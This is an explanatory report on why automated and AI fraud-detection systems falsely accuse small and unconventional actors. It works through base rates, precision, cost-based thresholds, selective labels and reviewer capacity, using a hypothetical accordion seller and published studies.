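# False fraud accusations by AI systems against small and unconventional actors

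## What an automated fraud flag is and how it can be wrong

An automated fraud flag is a computer system's output that marks a person, an account, a payment or an item as possibly fraudulent. Banks flag card payments, online marketplaces flag sellers and reviews, and tax and benefit offices flag returns and claims. A flag is only a suspicion, but the institution may respond with a penalty, such as banning the account, freezing a balance, withholding a payment or demanding money back. Some flags go to a member of staff who reviews and closes the case without the flagged person ever hearing of it. Others trigger a penalty within a second or two.

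Every such system flags some honest people. This report is about two overlapping groups of them, small actors and unconventional actors. A small actor is a person or organisation with little revenue, audience or bargaining power relative to the institution judging it, such as a one-person shop on a marketplace with millions of sellers. An unconventional actor is an honest one whose behaviour, income, documents or work differ from the patterns that a system treats as normal. Some actors fit only one definition, such as a village bakery, which is small but quite conventional, or a large charity that carries cash into a war zone, which is unconventional. Many actors fit both, and many of those also have a thin record, meaning a history too short or sparse to support a confident judgement.

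### Why institutions automate

The most obvious reason to automate fraud checks is that no workforce could review the volume of activity. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company rejected 1.1 billion attempts to create customer accounts in 2025, or about three million a day. It also blocked close to 195 million of the 1.3 billion ratings and reviews it processed and terminated 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns.

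The FBI received about 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $17.7 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) puts the cost of fraud and error to the British public sector at between £55 billion and £81 billion in 2023-24. That range includes honest mistakes as well as crime.

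Speed also matters, because recovering money once it has left is slow, expensive and often unsuccessful, as the National Audit Office points out. A check before payment is therefore worth more than one after it. Attacks also come in bursts. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) studied nine weeks of payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and in one of those weeks a single coordinated attack accounted for 206 of the 235 confirmed frauds. A team reviewing such cases by hand the following week would have been too late for most of them. The victims of fraud are often small actors themselves, so automated detection is also more than a convenience for large institutions.

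### From data to appeal

Dorota, a hypothetical seller, repairs old accordions and sells them on a large online marketplace. She sells about two a month, mostly to strangers abroad, for €400 to €3,000 each.

The marketplace starts by collecting data. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) lists what the company requires from new sellers: government-issued identification, business credentials, bank statements and proof of address. Amazon checks these against other databases where it can, then keeps monitoring the account for unusual activity and for links to people it has removed before. Institutions also buy signals from outside. The National Audit Office describes a commercial tool that uses the age of an email address and mouse movements that suggest someone is pasting in login details. Dorota's file shows a new email address, a workshop she shares with a courier firm,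 and a bank account in her married name. Then a folk-music magazine prints an article about her, and she receives eleven orders in two days.

Next the system turns the data into a risk score. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) draw on their experience at the travel site Booking.com to describe the usual arrangement, in which a decision system combines a statistical model with rules written by investigators. A bank might have a rule that picks out several small payments into the same account, because thieves test an account that way before a scam. Staff can add a rule as soon as they see a new kind of attack, and rely on it until the model learns to detect that attack.

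The model is usually a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns which combinations of features went with fraud in past cases labelled fraudulent or honest. It then scores new cases, each in well under a second and at almost no cost. Its weakness is that it can learn only from the labels it gets.

Large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, have joined these two more recently. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that platforms mostly keep them for cases that the cheaper tools leave unclear, because running one on everything is often too slow and expensive. It also describes models that label training data, summarise evidence for human reviewers, draft explanations of decisions and audit past decisions for bias. *SHERLOCK* (2025), a paper on fraud investigation at the Chinese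 retailer JD.com, warns that general-purpose models without specialised knowledge often produce spurious reasoning.

A language model can add a comparison of the present case with the person's own past. Tan and colleagues first gave the models a single payment to judge, and all of them did worse than a conventional classifier. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 21.6 percentage points less of the fraud. When they added the user's recent transactions, the same model caught 5 points more than the classifier. It was better at avoiding wrong blocks only for users with some history, and this advantage grew as the history got longer, so newcomers gained little. In another setup, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could keep free-text notes on its past mistakes, it blocked 41% of all transactions in a sample where about 5% were fraudulent.

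An automated system flags or penalises a payment or account only when its score crosses a threshold. The Coinbase researchers' model rates each payment from 1 to 5, and payments rated 4 or 5 are blocked. Amazon's Account Health Rating instead falls with each policy violation, and Amazon suspends sellers whose rating drops too low. Dorota's marketplace scores risk out of 100 and acts on scores above 80, so it acts on her score of 82.

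Tax and colleagues describe a range of responses to a flag, from no intervention, to a request for more verification, to an outright block. The system can either act by itself or pass the case to an investigator. In Dorota's case, the marketplace hides her listings and freezes €6,200.

Review may come before or after the penalty, and the reviewer need not be human. *Traceable LLM Reasoning for Fake-Order Fraud Detection* (You, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company ByteDance that looks for orders placed to inflate a merchant's sales or an influencer's standing. Rules pick out suspicious orders, a language model does the first review, and experts take the cases it escalates. The model reviews in a few seconds an order that used to take a person over ten minutes, and it cut the first-stage manual workload by 94%. Dorota's reviewer sees a burst of orders,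 a shared address and two surnames, but not the magazine article, because nobody collected it.

She can appeal and send the article, her repair invoices and her marriage certificate. This may be the first time anyone considers evidence from outside the institution's own data. Researchers have paid appeals little attention. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026), a survey of language models in this work, lists them among the least developed areas.

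### The four possible outcomes

Any system that sorts people into flagged and not flagged can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | The actor committed fraud | The actor is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive: the system catches a seller of counterfeits | False positive: the system flags Dorota |
| **Not flagged** | False negative: a seller of counterfeits carries on | True negative: an honest seller carries on |

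The false positive rate is the share of honest actors whom the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged actors who are fraudulent, and the base rate is the share of all screened actors who are fraudulent. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. An honest seller needs the false positive rate to know how likely they are to be flagged, while a reviewer needs the precision to know how likely a flagged seller is to be fraudulent. Where fraud is rare, a system can have both a low false positive rate and low precision.

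In the four-week ByteDance trial, the language model reviewed about 10,000 orders that the rules had already flagged. Its precision was 91.8%, against 75.2% for the ordinary first-stage human reviewers. So about 8 in every 100 orders that the model called fraudulent were honest in the experts' judgement, compared with about 25 in 100 for the human reviewers. This result counts against assuming that a human reviewer is always the safer choice. The trial did not measure the share of all honest merchants who came under suspicion, because it covered only orders the rules had flagged.

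Definitions of a false positive also vary. The National Audit Office counts a flag as a false positive only if the case turns out not to be "actually incorrect". Flagging a benefit claimant who was overpaid through an honest mistake would therefore count as a successful detection. Under the definition used here, a fraud flag on that claimant is a false positive.

### Three kinds of error

A flag can be wrong because the data behind it are wrong, as when the system merges two people's records or an employer's return spells a name differently. England's Department for Education checks whether apprentices are in work by comparing its records with tax data. It has run over 250,000 new apprenticeships through this check. In mid-2025, 7% of them, at least 17,500, were in doubt, and the department was still planning work to find out whether the cause was mismatched data or fraud and error, which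 affects a training provider's funding.

In other cases the facts are right but nobody has broken a rule. Dorota did receive eleven orders in two days. Another example, from You and colleagues, is a legitimate merchant with several branches, whose frequent transactions, returning customers and unusual geographic pattern can look just like faked sales. A change to the website can also cause this error, because customers start to behave differently and a system that looks for outliers finds thousands. Since the data is already correct in these cases, the reviewer needs an explanation for it.

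The remaining kind of error is a disproportionate penalty. Suppose Dorota had failed to update her workshop address within the required time, and the marketplace permanently closed her account and kept the €6,200. The system would have detected a real breach, and the company might well count the flag as a success. A response can also be disproportionate before anyone has established the facts, as when a company freezes a seller's whole balance because of doubts about one order. Even accurate error rates for the flag do not measure this kind of error.

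### Why the truth often stays unknown

All these measures assume that somebody eventually learns who committed fraud, but for blocked payments that often does not happen. If a bank lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder usually notices and demands the money back, so the bank learns of its mistake within days or weeks. If the bank blocks an honest payment, no later event reveals the error. Tax and colleagues conclude that a blocked transaction remains only suspected fraud and should not count as confirmed fraud.

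Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Whether anyone observes the outcome depends on an earlier decision, so the known cases are not a random sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. It also notes that medicine has long faced a similar problem, since doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test.

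A tax audit can confirm fraud, but a firm without a confirmed fraud may have escaped audit or fooled the auditor. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which uses audit records from part of the Greek energy market, therefore treats such firms as unknown rather than honest. Of the six firms its model ranked as most suspicious, the tax authority had already reinspected two and found both noncompliant. This result is encouraging for the highest-ranked firms, but it is a very small check and doesn't provide a false positive rate.

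A direct way to find out how many blocks are wrong is to let a random share of transactions through regardless of their score and check which were honest. This costs money, because some of them will be fraudulent. The Coinbase researchers instead looked at payments that scored 3, which had gone through, to make a reasonable estimate of how many of those that scored 4 were honest.

Test data can also hide errors. The ByteDance team drew its honest examples partly from expensive purchases and from users with long, rich histories, then removed honest examples that showed patterns typical of fraud. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many of the unusual honest cases that a system is most likely to get wrong. In the live trial, senior experts decided what was true from the same evidence that the production workflow used, so they too would have missed any fact that cleared a merchant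 but wasn't in the file. Wrong flags can then lead to more wrong flags. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud system whose false positives entered its later data as fraud, and warned that the resulting unfairness between groups could defeat attempts to correct it.

A published success figure can therefore include mistaken flags. Amazon reports that it blocked more than 99.9% of "suspected infringing listings" before a brand owner had to report them, but that percentage would be the same even if many of the suspicions were mistaken. Apple calls the same $2.2 billion "potentially fraudulent transactions" in its headline and "fraudulent transactions" further down, and publishes no estimate of how much of it came from honest customers. Gabani examined 18 studies of language models in fraud work and investigation, and none tested calibration, which means checking whether, for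 example, about 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent.

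## Why most flags can be wrong when fraud is rare

A system that flags only 1 in 100 honest people can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. When honest people greatly outnumber fraudsters, that 1 in 100 can be more people than all the fraudsters the system catches.

Suppose that Dorota's marketplace has 1,000,000 sellers and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are fraudulent. Its system flags 90% of the fraudulent sellers (the detection rate) and 1% of the honest ones (the false positive rate). It therefore flags 4,500 fraudulent sellers and 9,950 of the 995,000 honest ones. Only 31% of the 14,450 flagged sellers have committed fraud.

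### Bayes' rule

This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the theorem that gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence comes in. Here the hypothesis is that a seller is fraudulent, and the evidence is the flag. The rule gives precision in terms of three rates:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

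The marketplace's numbers give 0.0045 ÷ (0.0045 + 0.00995), or 31%.

Before a seller is flagged, the odds that the seller is fraudulent are 1 to 199. A fraudulent seller is 90 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (90% against 1%), so a flag multiplies those odds by 90, to 90 to 199. The flag is strong evidence, but fraud is so rare that the flagged seller is still more likely to be honest.

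People often leave out the starting probability, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to automated alarms for computer break-ins, using a hypothetical installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by attackers. Even if the system caught every attack, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% would lower the share of alarms that were correct only from about 66% to 58%, so the false positive rate matters far more in this example.

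A very low detection rate does hurt precision, though. Pande and Zeng (2026) tested simple rules on artificial bank-account data in *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*. Their best rules flagged only about 0.015% of honest cases, yet precision was 48% because the rules caught less than 1% of the fraud. An institution can raise precision by acting only on the highest scores, but then more fraud gets through. The model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reached 86% precision but missed 72% of the fraudulent transactions.

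### The same market, split by size

The marketplace's 31% is an average over different kinds of sellers. Suppose 200,000 of them are small and 800,000 are established, and the system catches 90% of the fraud in each group. Suppose also that fraud is more common among the small sellers, and that the system flags a larger share of honest small sellers than of honest established ones.

| | Small sellers | Established sellers | Whole market |
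|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fraudulent sellers | 2,000 (1%) | 3,000 (0.375%) | 5,000 (0.5%) |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 2,700 | 4,500 |
| False positive rate | 4% | about 0.255% | 1% |
| Wrong flags | 7,920 | 2,030 | 9,950 |
| Precision | 19% | 57% | 31% |

Small sellers are a fifth of the market and receive about four fifths of the wrong flags. An honest small seller is roughly 16 times as likely to be flagged as an honest established one.

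Small sellers commit fraud more often in this example, which by itself would make flags on them more reliable. If the false positive rate were 1% for all sellers, precision would be 48% for small sellers and 25% for established ones. Small sellers' higher false positive rate reverses this. A flag on an established seller multiplies the odds of fraud by about 350, and a flag on a small seller by only 22.5. A reviewer told that "about a third of our flags are right" will be too suspicious of Dorota and not suspicious enough of a large shop.

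These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured the same effect outside fraud. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a program that scans stock-index futures for sudden price moves and records each as an economic announcement, and they checked every result against the official calendars. Precision was 100% on the dates of US central bank meetings, 91% on the first Fridays of the month, when job figures usually come out, and 18% on a range of mid-month days, about a tenth of which had an inflation report. Pooled precision was 41%, which is not close to the figure for any of the three groups.

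### Accuracy and balanced tests

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when fraud is rare. The marketplace's system is right about 989,550 of its million sellers, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A program that never flagged anybody would be 99.5% accurate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the general point that a model can be 99% accurate without detecting a single rare case.

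Precision is also misleading if it comes from a test set with an unrealistic share of fraud. Suppose the marketplace tests its system on 500 fraudulent and 500 honest sellers, and it flags 450 of the fraudulent sellers and 5 of the honest ones. Its precision on this test is 99%, but the same system's precision is only 31% in the real market, where fraud is much rarer.

Balanced test sets are useful because fraud is scarce. A random sample of 1,000 sellers would contain only about five fraudulent ones, too few to measure the detection rate. A balanced set contains enough to measure that rate, and anyone who knows the real base rate can then calculate the expected precision. But 500 honest cases are too few to measure a very low false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected number of wrong flags among them is only 0.5.

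Huang and colleagues show that a test with too many real cases can hide a very high error rate. Their program wrongly accepted about 36% of the empty periods it examined, but these errors could not appear on the central bank's meeting dates, which had no empty periods. On the mid-month days, precision was 18%. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, while averaging the precision on the two easier sets would have predicted 95.5%.

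An unrealistic test can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images. A system combining several detectors looked like a better choice than a rival on the test set, but its false positive rate was more than nine times as high. If 1% of images were AI-generated, its precision would therefore be 13%, compared with 57% for the rival.

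### Precision at realistic base rates

In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) measured how precision falls as fraud gets rarer, using phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. They note that three earlier detection systems had been tested on sets that were half phishing. They collected about 617,000 pages, and most of the honest ones came from real users' browsing. They used part of this collection to build 975 test sets with base rates between 0.05% and 5%. The table gives precision at the threshold where each model catches 90% of the phishing. The first model was trained on this task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, was only given instructions.

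| Share of pages that are phishing | Best trained model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | 86% | 79% |
| 1% | 54% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05% | 9% | 4% |

At a base rate of 0.5%, one model's precision is above the invented marketplace's 31% and the other's is below it. The researchers removed some of the easiest phishing pages, so precision on ordinary traffic may be somewhat higher. Newer models may also do better, but precision falls at low base rates for any model that makes some mistakes.

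Payment fraud is rarer still. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), about 0.015% of card payments in Europe were fraudulent in 2024, or 0.033% by value. If the marketplace's system screened payments with the 0.015% base rate, its precision would be 1.3%. For half its flags to be correct, it could flag no more than about 1 in 7,400 honest payments. The report's figures leave out fraud that banks stopped in time, so the base rate among attempted payments is higher, but probably still very low.

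In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, with fraud at 0.0056% of payments. That was the share of payments in 2025 that customers disputed and banks accepted as fraud, so it leaves out unreported cases. Their model scored a random fraudulent payment higher than a random honest one about 94% of the time, a common measure of accuracy called AUC. Yet only about 6% of the payments it sent for review came from fraud victims. Some of the rest were made by criminals moving stolen money on, so not all of them were mistakes. AUC doesn't depend on how rare fraud is, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee that most flags are correct.

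All these calculations assume that the false positive rate measured in testing still holds in use. That is too optimistic when the honest people in the new setting behave differently, though Huang and colleagues treat the rate as the figure that carries over between settings. *CyberCane* (2026) examined email filters whose thresholds developers had set on public collections of mail. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day and can tolerate 100 false alarms would get about 2,000 from these filters. The same filters separated phishing from honest mail well when their thresholds were set on the organisation's own mail. A published false positive rate may be a poor guide for an unconventional actor, because it may describe people quite unlike them.

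### Repeated screening

Many systems check the same person repeatedly. Suppose the marketplace runs a daily check with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the checks are independent, an honest seller's chance of getting through a year without a flag is 0.999 to the power of 365, or about 69%. That leaves about a 31% chance of at least one wrong flag in a year.

Most of what the system looks at stays the same from day to day, so the checks usually aren't independent. Dorota will still share her workshop with the courier firm tomorrow, and her bank account will still be in her married name. If the checks were fully independent, about 304,000 of the 995,000 honest sellers would be wrongly flagged at least once during the year. If they were completely dependent, the same 995 honest sellers would be flagged every day and no others would be. Either way, the expected total is about 363,000 wrong flags.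 Dependence therefore reduces the number of honest sellers who are wrongly flagged, but the errors fall repeatedly on the few whose circumstances happen to look suspicious.

One flag can also lead to another. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a Brazilian rule under which a bank that has marked a customer for suspected fraud must reject all the customer's Pix payments except refunds. The marking lasts five years, although customers can now contest it. An institution could record when it has cleared someone and stop repeating the same flag.

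Precision can also fall from one check to the next, because the marketplace removes the fraudsters it catches while the honest sellers stay. After the first check of the original market, 500 fraudulent sellers remain. A second, independent check with the same error rates would produce 450 correct flags and 9,950 wrong ones, a precision of 4%, if the marketplace had reinstated everyone it wrongly flagged and no new fraudsters had arrived.

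Staff who see mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Axelsson gives a calculation in which a system produces 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and expects that by then nobody would bother to react. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes one way to limit the problem at Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in Southeast Asia. Grab's system scores drivers and merchants every day for signs that fraudsters are using them to cash out. Over more than 30 days without an attack, none of the more than 1,000 drivers and merchants studied scored above about 30, so He and Loh set the threshold at 40.

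### When low precision is acceptable

A system with low precision can still be acceptable, because the harm also depends on what happens after the flag. If the marketplace asks each of its 14,450 flagged sellers for one more document, it briefly inconveniences 9,950 honest sellers and has a chance to stop 4,500 fraudsters. If it bans them all, 9,950 honest sellers lose their shops.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a hypothetical defence against callers who use AI to impersonate someone, such as a chief executive asking for an urgent transfer. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 of them attacks, it stops 90 attacks and interrupts 999 legitimate calls, a precision of 8.3%. Ho, Khushu and Raza argue that many false alarms may be worth accepting if the interruption is a call back to confirm a large transfer, but not if the system blocks routine calls. Checking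 only high-value requests would also raise the proportion of attacks among the calls checked, and so the precision.

In the Pix simulation, an alert holds a payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and the payment goes through if no analyst reviews it in that time. With six analysts and a rule that blocked payments with the very highest scores outright, the share of victims' money lost fell from 79% to 12%. Analysts refused about 360 honest payments in 20 days. The simulation assumes that they refuse 3% of the honest payments they review, so they reviewed roughly 12,000, nearly all of which were only delayed. The researchers warn that their loss figures are optimistic, but the example shows how a system can be useful even when most of its alerts are wrong.

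The first check also makes the next decision more reliable, because 31% of the marketplace's flagged sellers are fraudulent, a much higher base rate than among all sellers. A second check with the same error rates would flag 4,050 of these fraudulent sellers and about 100 of the honest ones, for a precision of 98%. This holds only if the second check uses different evidence. A reviewer who sees the same shared address and the same two surnames is likely to repeat the first mistake.

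He and Loh report a real case of this kind, in which fake passengers used discount coupons on invented trips with complicit drivers. Flagging every coupon user had a precision of about 16%, because honest passengers use coupons too. Flagging only coupon users linked to drivers with an improbable concentration of them raised precision to 91% and still caught over 99% of the known fraudsters. An honest passenger who had used a coupon with one of those drivers could still be among the 9% of flagged users who were not fraudsters.

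In their other case, which involved stolen credit cards, the measured precision was only 17% because the police list used to check the flags was incomplete. He and Loh looked up 20 flagged users who were not on the list about 15 months later. All 20 accounts had been deactivated, so they estimate that the true precision was at least 87%. Case notes pointed to payment fraud, but the platform itself decides which accounts to deactivate, so this is weaker evidence than confirmed fraud.

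## How the threshold is set and who pays for mistakes

Lowering a threshold catches more fraud and penalises more honest people. An institution should set the threshold by weighing the harm from missed fraud against the harm from false accusations, but its actual choice depends on whose harm it counts.

### The cost-minimising threshold

Suppose a system estimates that a seller is fraudulent with probability p. If the institution penalises the seller, it makes a mistake only if the seller is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If it leaves the seller alone, its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed fraud. Penalising is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

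p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a simple case of Elkan's (2001) rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. The simple case assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, and it needs a real probability. Dorota's score of 82 is a position on the marketplace's own scale, and could mean an 82% chance of fraud or an 8% chance.

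A hypothetical platform loses $500 for each fraudulent seller it misses and $25 in commission for each honest seller it bans. Its threshold, above which banning a seller saves it money on average, is a fraud probability of 25 ÷ 525, or about 4.8%. If 100 sellers each have a 5% chance of being fraudulent, then on average 5 are fraudulent and 95 are honest. Banning them all prevents $2,500 in fraud losses and gives up $2,375 in commission, so the platform gains $125. If a ban costs an honest seller $4,000, the 95 honest sellers lose $380,000 in total.

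Counting the seller's loss as well raises C_FP to $4,025 and the threshold to 4,025 ÷ 4,525, or about 89%, even though the model and the sellers are the same. An institution that doesn't bear the losses of the people it accuses will therefore penalise too readily. In this example, a 5% threshold would be right for everyone concerned only if each missed fraud did $80,500 of harm.

The problem is worst for people who bring the institution little revenue relative to the damage they could do. If a seller brought in $250 instead of $25 and could do the same $500 of damage, the platform's own threshold would rise from 5% to 33%. If the possible damage also grew tenfold, the threshold would stay at 5%. Dorota fares badly on this measure because she makes about two sales a month and a single missing accordion could mean a €3,000 refund.

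The platform could also pay someone to review the case. Suppose a review costs $10 and always reaches the right answer. If the platform counted only its own costs, it would review sellers with a 2% to 60% chance of fraud and ban everyone above 60% without a review. If it also counted the seller's loss, it would review almost everyone above 2%. If a review cost more than about $24, a platform counting only its own costs would never pay for one, even though a review could be worth up to about $445 with the seller's loss included. This is probably one reason why small sellers struggle to get a person to review their case.

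### Customers, competitors and victims

A real platform has more to lose from a wrong ban than one $25 commission. If it expected $25 a month from the seller for three years, it would lose $900 and its threshold would rise to 64%. Other sellers may also hear of the ban and move to a competitor. These pressures are weak where sellers have nowhere else to go. If buyers choose another seller on the same platform, the platform may not lose even the first $25.

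A firm's fraud checks can also lose business for other companies. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of British rules on payment scams, includes a report that one payment firm began asking customers for a card-reader check when they first paid a merchant directly from their bank account. The share of customers who completed such payments fell by about ten percentage points, and merchants lost some of those sales.

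An institution may be too lenient when the accused brings in a lot of money. According to internal documents obtained by the Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. By the formula, a 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an advertiser costs 19 times as much as missing a fraudulent one. Fraudulent advertisers pay for their ads too, and users bear most of the losses, which helps explain that ratio. Meta was earning about $7 billion a year from the ads it considered most likely to be scams. Fortune (2025) reports that it also capped the revenue it would give up by acting on suspicious ads at 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million.

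Meta's tolerance varied with the size of the advertiser. PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* says that Meta blocked small advertisers after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Likely scammers below the 95% threshold paid higher ad rates as a penalty, so an honest advertiser whom the system wrongly suspected would also have paid more. Meta replied, in Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, that it had set targets for reducing scams and that user reports of them had halved in a year.

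The calculation should count fraud victims' losses as much as those of the accused. In a British survey that Frontier Economics used, only 15% of scam victims said the scam had not affected them in the long term, and 21% had felt depressed or anxious. Getting the money back does not undo these effects. If each fraud on the invented platform also did $1,500 of uncompensated harm to buyers, the threshold that counts everyone's losses would fall from 89% to 67%. That is still far above the platform's 5%, but larger harm to victims or milder penalties would close the gap.

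### Checking more or punishing harder

Institutions also choose how closely to check people and how severe to make the penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) model this choice mathematically in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. In their model, a firm such as a lender announces how it scores applicants, how likely it is to detect a false claim, and what happens to anyone it catches. Each applicant then decides whether to earn acceptance honestly, make false claims, or give up.

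In the paper's example, acceptance is worth 1, earning a credential costs 0.6 and faking a statement of assets costs 0.2. An applicant caught faking loses the acceptance and a further penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss from being caught is 0.1. This brings the expected cost of faking to 0.3, which is less than the cost of the credential, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, the expected cost of faking rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

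Faking saves this applicant 0.4, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss when caught reaches 0.4. A 20% chance of losing 2 deters faking as much as a 5% chance of losing 8, because both products equal 0.4.

The two policies affect honest applicants very differently. Under the model's assumptions, checks wrongly flag some of them, in proportion to the amount of checking, and those applicants suffer the same penalty as cheats. Each check costs the firm money, and each wrong flag loses it a good applicant. The firm can reduce both losses by checking less and punishing harder, so a firm that ignores the harm of false accusations chooses the most severe penalty allowed and the least checking that still deters cheating. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's losses, includes that harm. Doubling a penalty is also assumed to more than double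 the harm, so the planner generally prefers milder penalties and more checking.

The firm's policy produces fewer false accusations than the planner's. With the cost values from one of the paper's simulations, the planner would set the loss when caught at about 4.8. If the law allowed 8, the firm would choose 8 and wrongly flag about 40% fewer honest applicants. But each wrongly flagged applicant would suffer nearly three times as much harm, and the total harm would be about two thirds higher. A low false positive rate is therefore not enough to show that a system treats honest people well.

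The planner's best penalty also doesn't depend on how tempting the fraud is, so when cheating pays better, the planner only checks more. But once there is enough checking to deter the cheats, any more only produces wrong flags, and at some point honest applicants stop applying.

This is a theoretical result, and it rests on several assumptions:

- Applicants know the policy and respond to it by calculating their costs and benefits.
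- The chance of detection depends on which claim somebody fakes, and not on how large the lie is.
- Wrong flags are equally likely for all honest applicants.
- The law caps the penalty. Without a cap, the firm would push penalties ever higher and checking towards zero.
- Each applicant meets the firm once and cannot appeal.

Dorota's marketplace fits some of these badly. It keeps its rules secret, so sellers respond to their guesses about the rules, and it wrongly flags mostly small sellers. The possibility of an appeal could also change the firm's choice, since people have more reason to contest a severe penalty.

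The paper also shows that when people differ in how much they would lose if caught, a uniform rate of checking first deters those with the most to lose. This is a weakness of account bans, because a professional fraudster may lose very little. A small payment firm told Frontier Economics that the fraudsters it blocked kept coming back from other accounts, and said "It's endless." Dorota would be much easier to deter because she has one shop and one reputation, but she was not going to commit fraud.

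### When reviewers are scarce

The simulation of Brazil's Pix payments by Zeimarani and colleagues shows how the number of reviewers affects wrongful blocks. They assume that refusing an honest payment does harm worth R$50 plus 2% of the amount, or about R$58 on an average payment of R$414. If fraud would mean losing the whole payment, refusing an average payment is justified once the probability of fraud reaches about 12%. Closing somebody's account does far more harm and would need a much higher threshold.

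The rule that blocked the highest-scoring payments outright added 43 wrongful refusals to the roughly 360 that the six analysts made. Halving the team cut the total from 404 to 127 because 77% of the alerts ran out of time and those payments went through by default. Fraud victims bore the cost, as the share of their money that was lost rose from 12% to 32%.

What happened to honest payers depended on that default. At the analysts' assumed error rate of 3%, the smaller team left more than 9,000 honest payments unreviewed, and all of them went through. If the rule had been to refuse unreviewed payments, the staff shortage would have blocked them. Dorota faces a rule like that, because her €6,200 stays frozen until somebody looks at her case.

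The share of alerts that expired depended on when analysts worked as well as how many there were. When the six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired. Scheduling the same hours to match the flow of payments reduced this to 2%.

The researchers also tried much weaker scoring models. The weakest gave so many payments the maximum score that the blocking rule refused about 422,800 honest ones, causing about R$24 million of harm. The share of victims' money lost still fell from 78% to 55%, so a bank that looked only at fraud losses would have thought the system was working. Counting the harm to honest payers, the total cost was 7.8 times the victims' money at stake, and doing nothing would have been better. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the researchers had to assume the harm of a wrongful block and the analysts' speed and accuracy.

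### Laws that make missed fraud expensive

Governments can raise C_FN by making institutions pay for the fraud they miss. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks somebody into sending money from their own account. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, and the firm that received the money pays half. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and some charities.

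Liability for fraud losses can greatly lower a receiving bank's threshold. Suppose that freezing an honest customer's incoming £1,000 costs the bank £20 in staff time and goodwill. If the bank bears none of the loss from fraud, it has no financial reason to freeze anything. If it must pay £500 when the payment turns out to be a scam, it saves money on average by freezing any such payment with more than about a 4% chance of being fraudulent (20 ÷ 520). The bank can seldom pass the cost back to the victim. According to Payment Systems Regulator (2026) figures, firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care.

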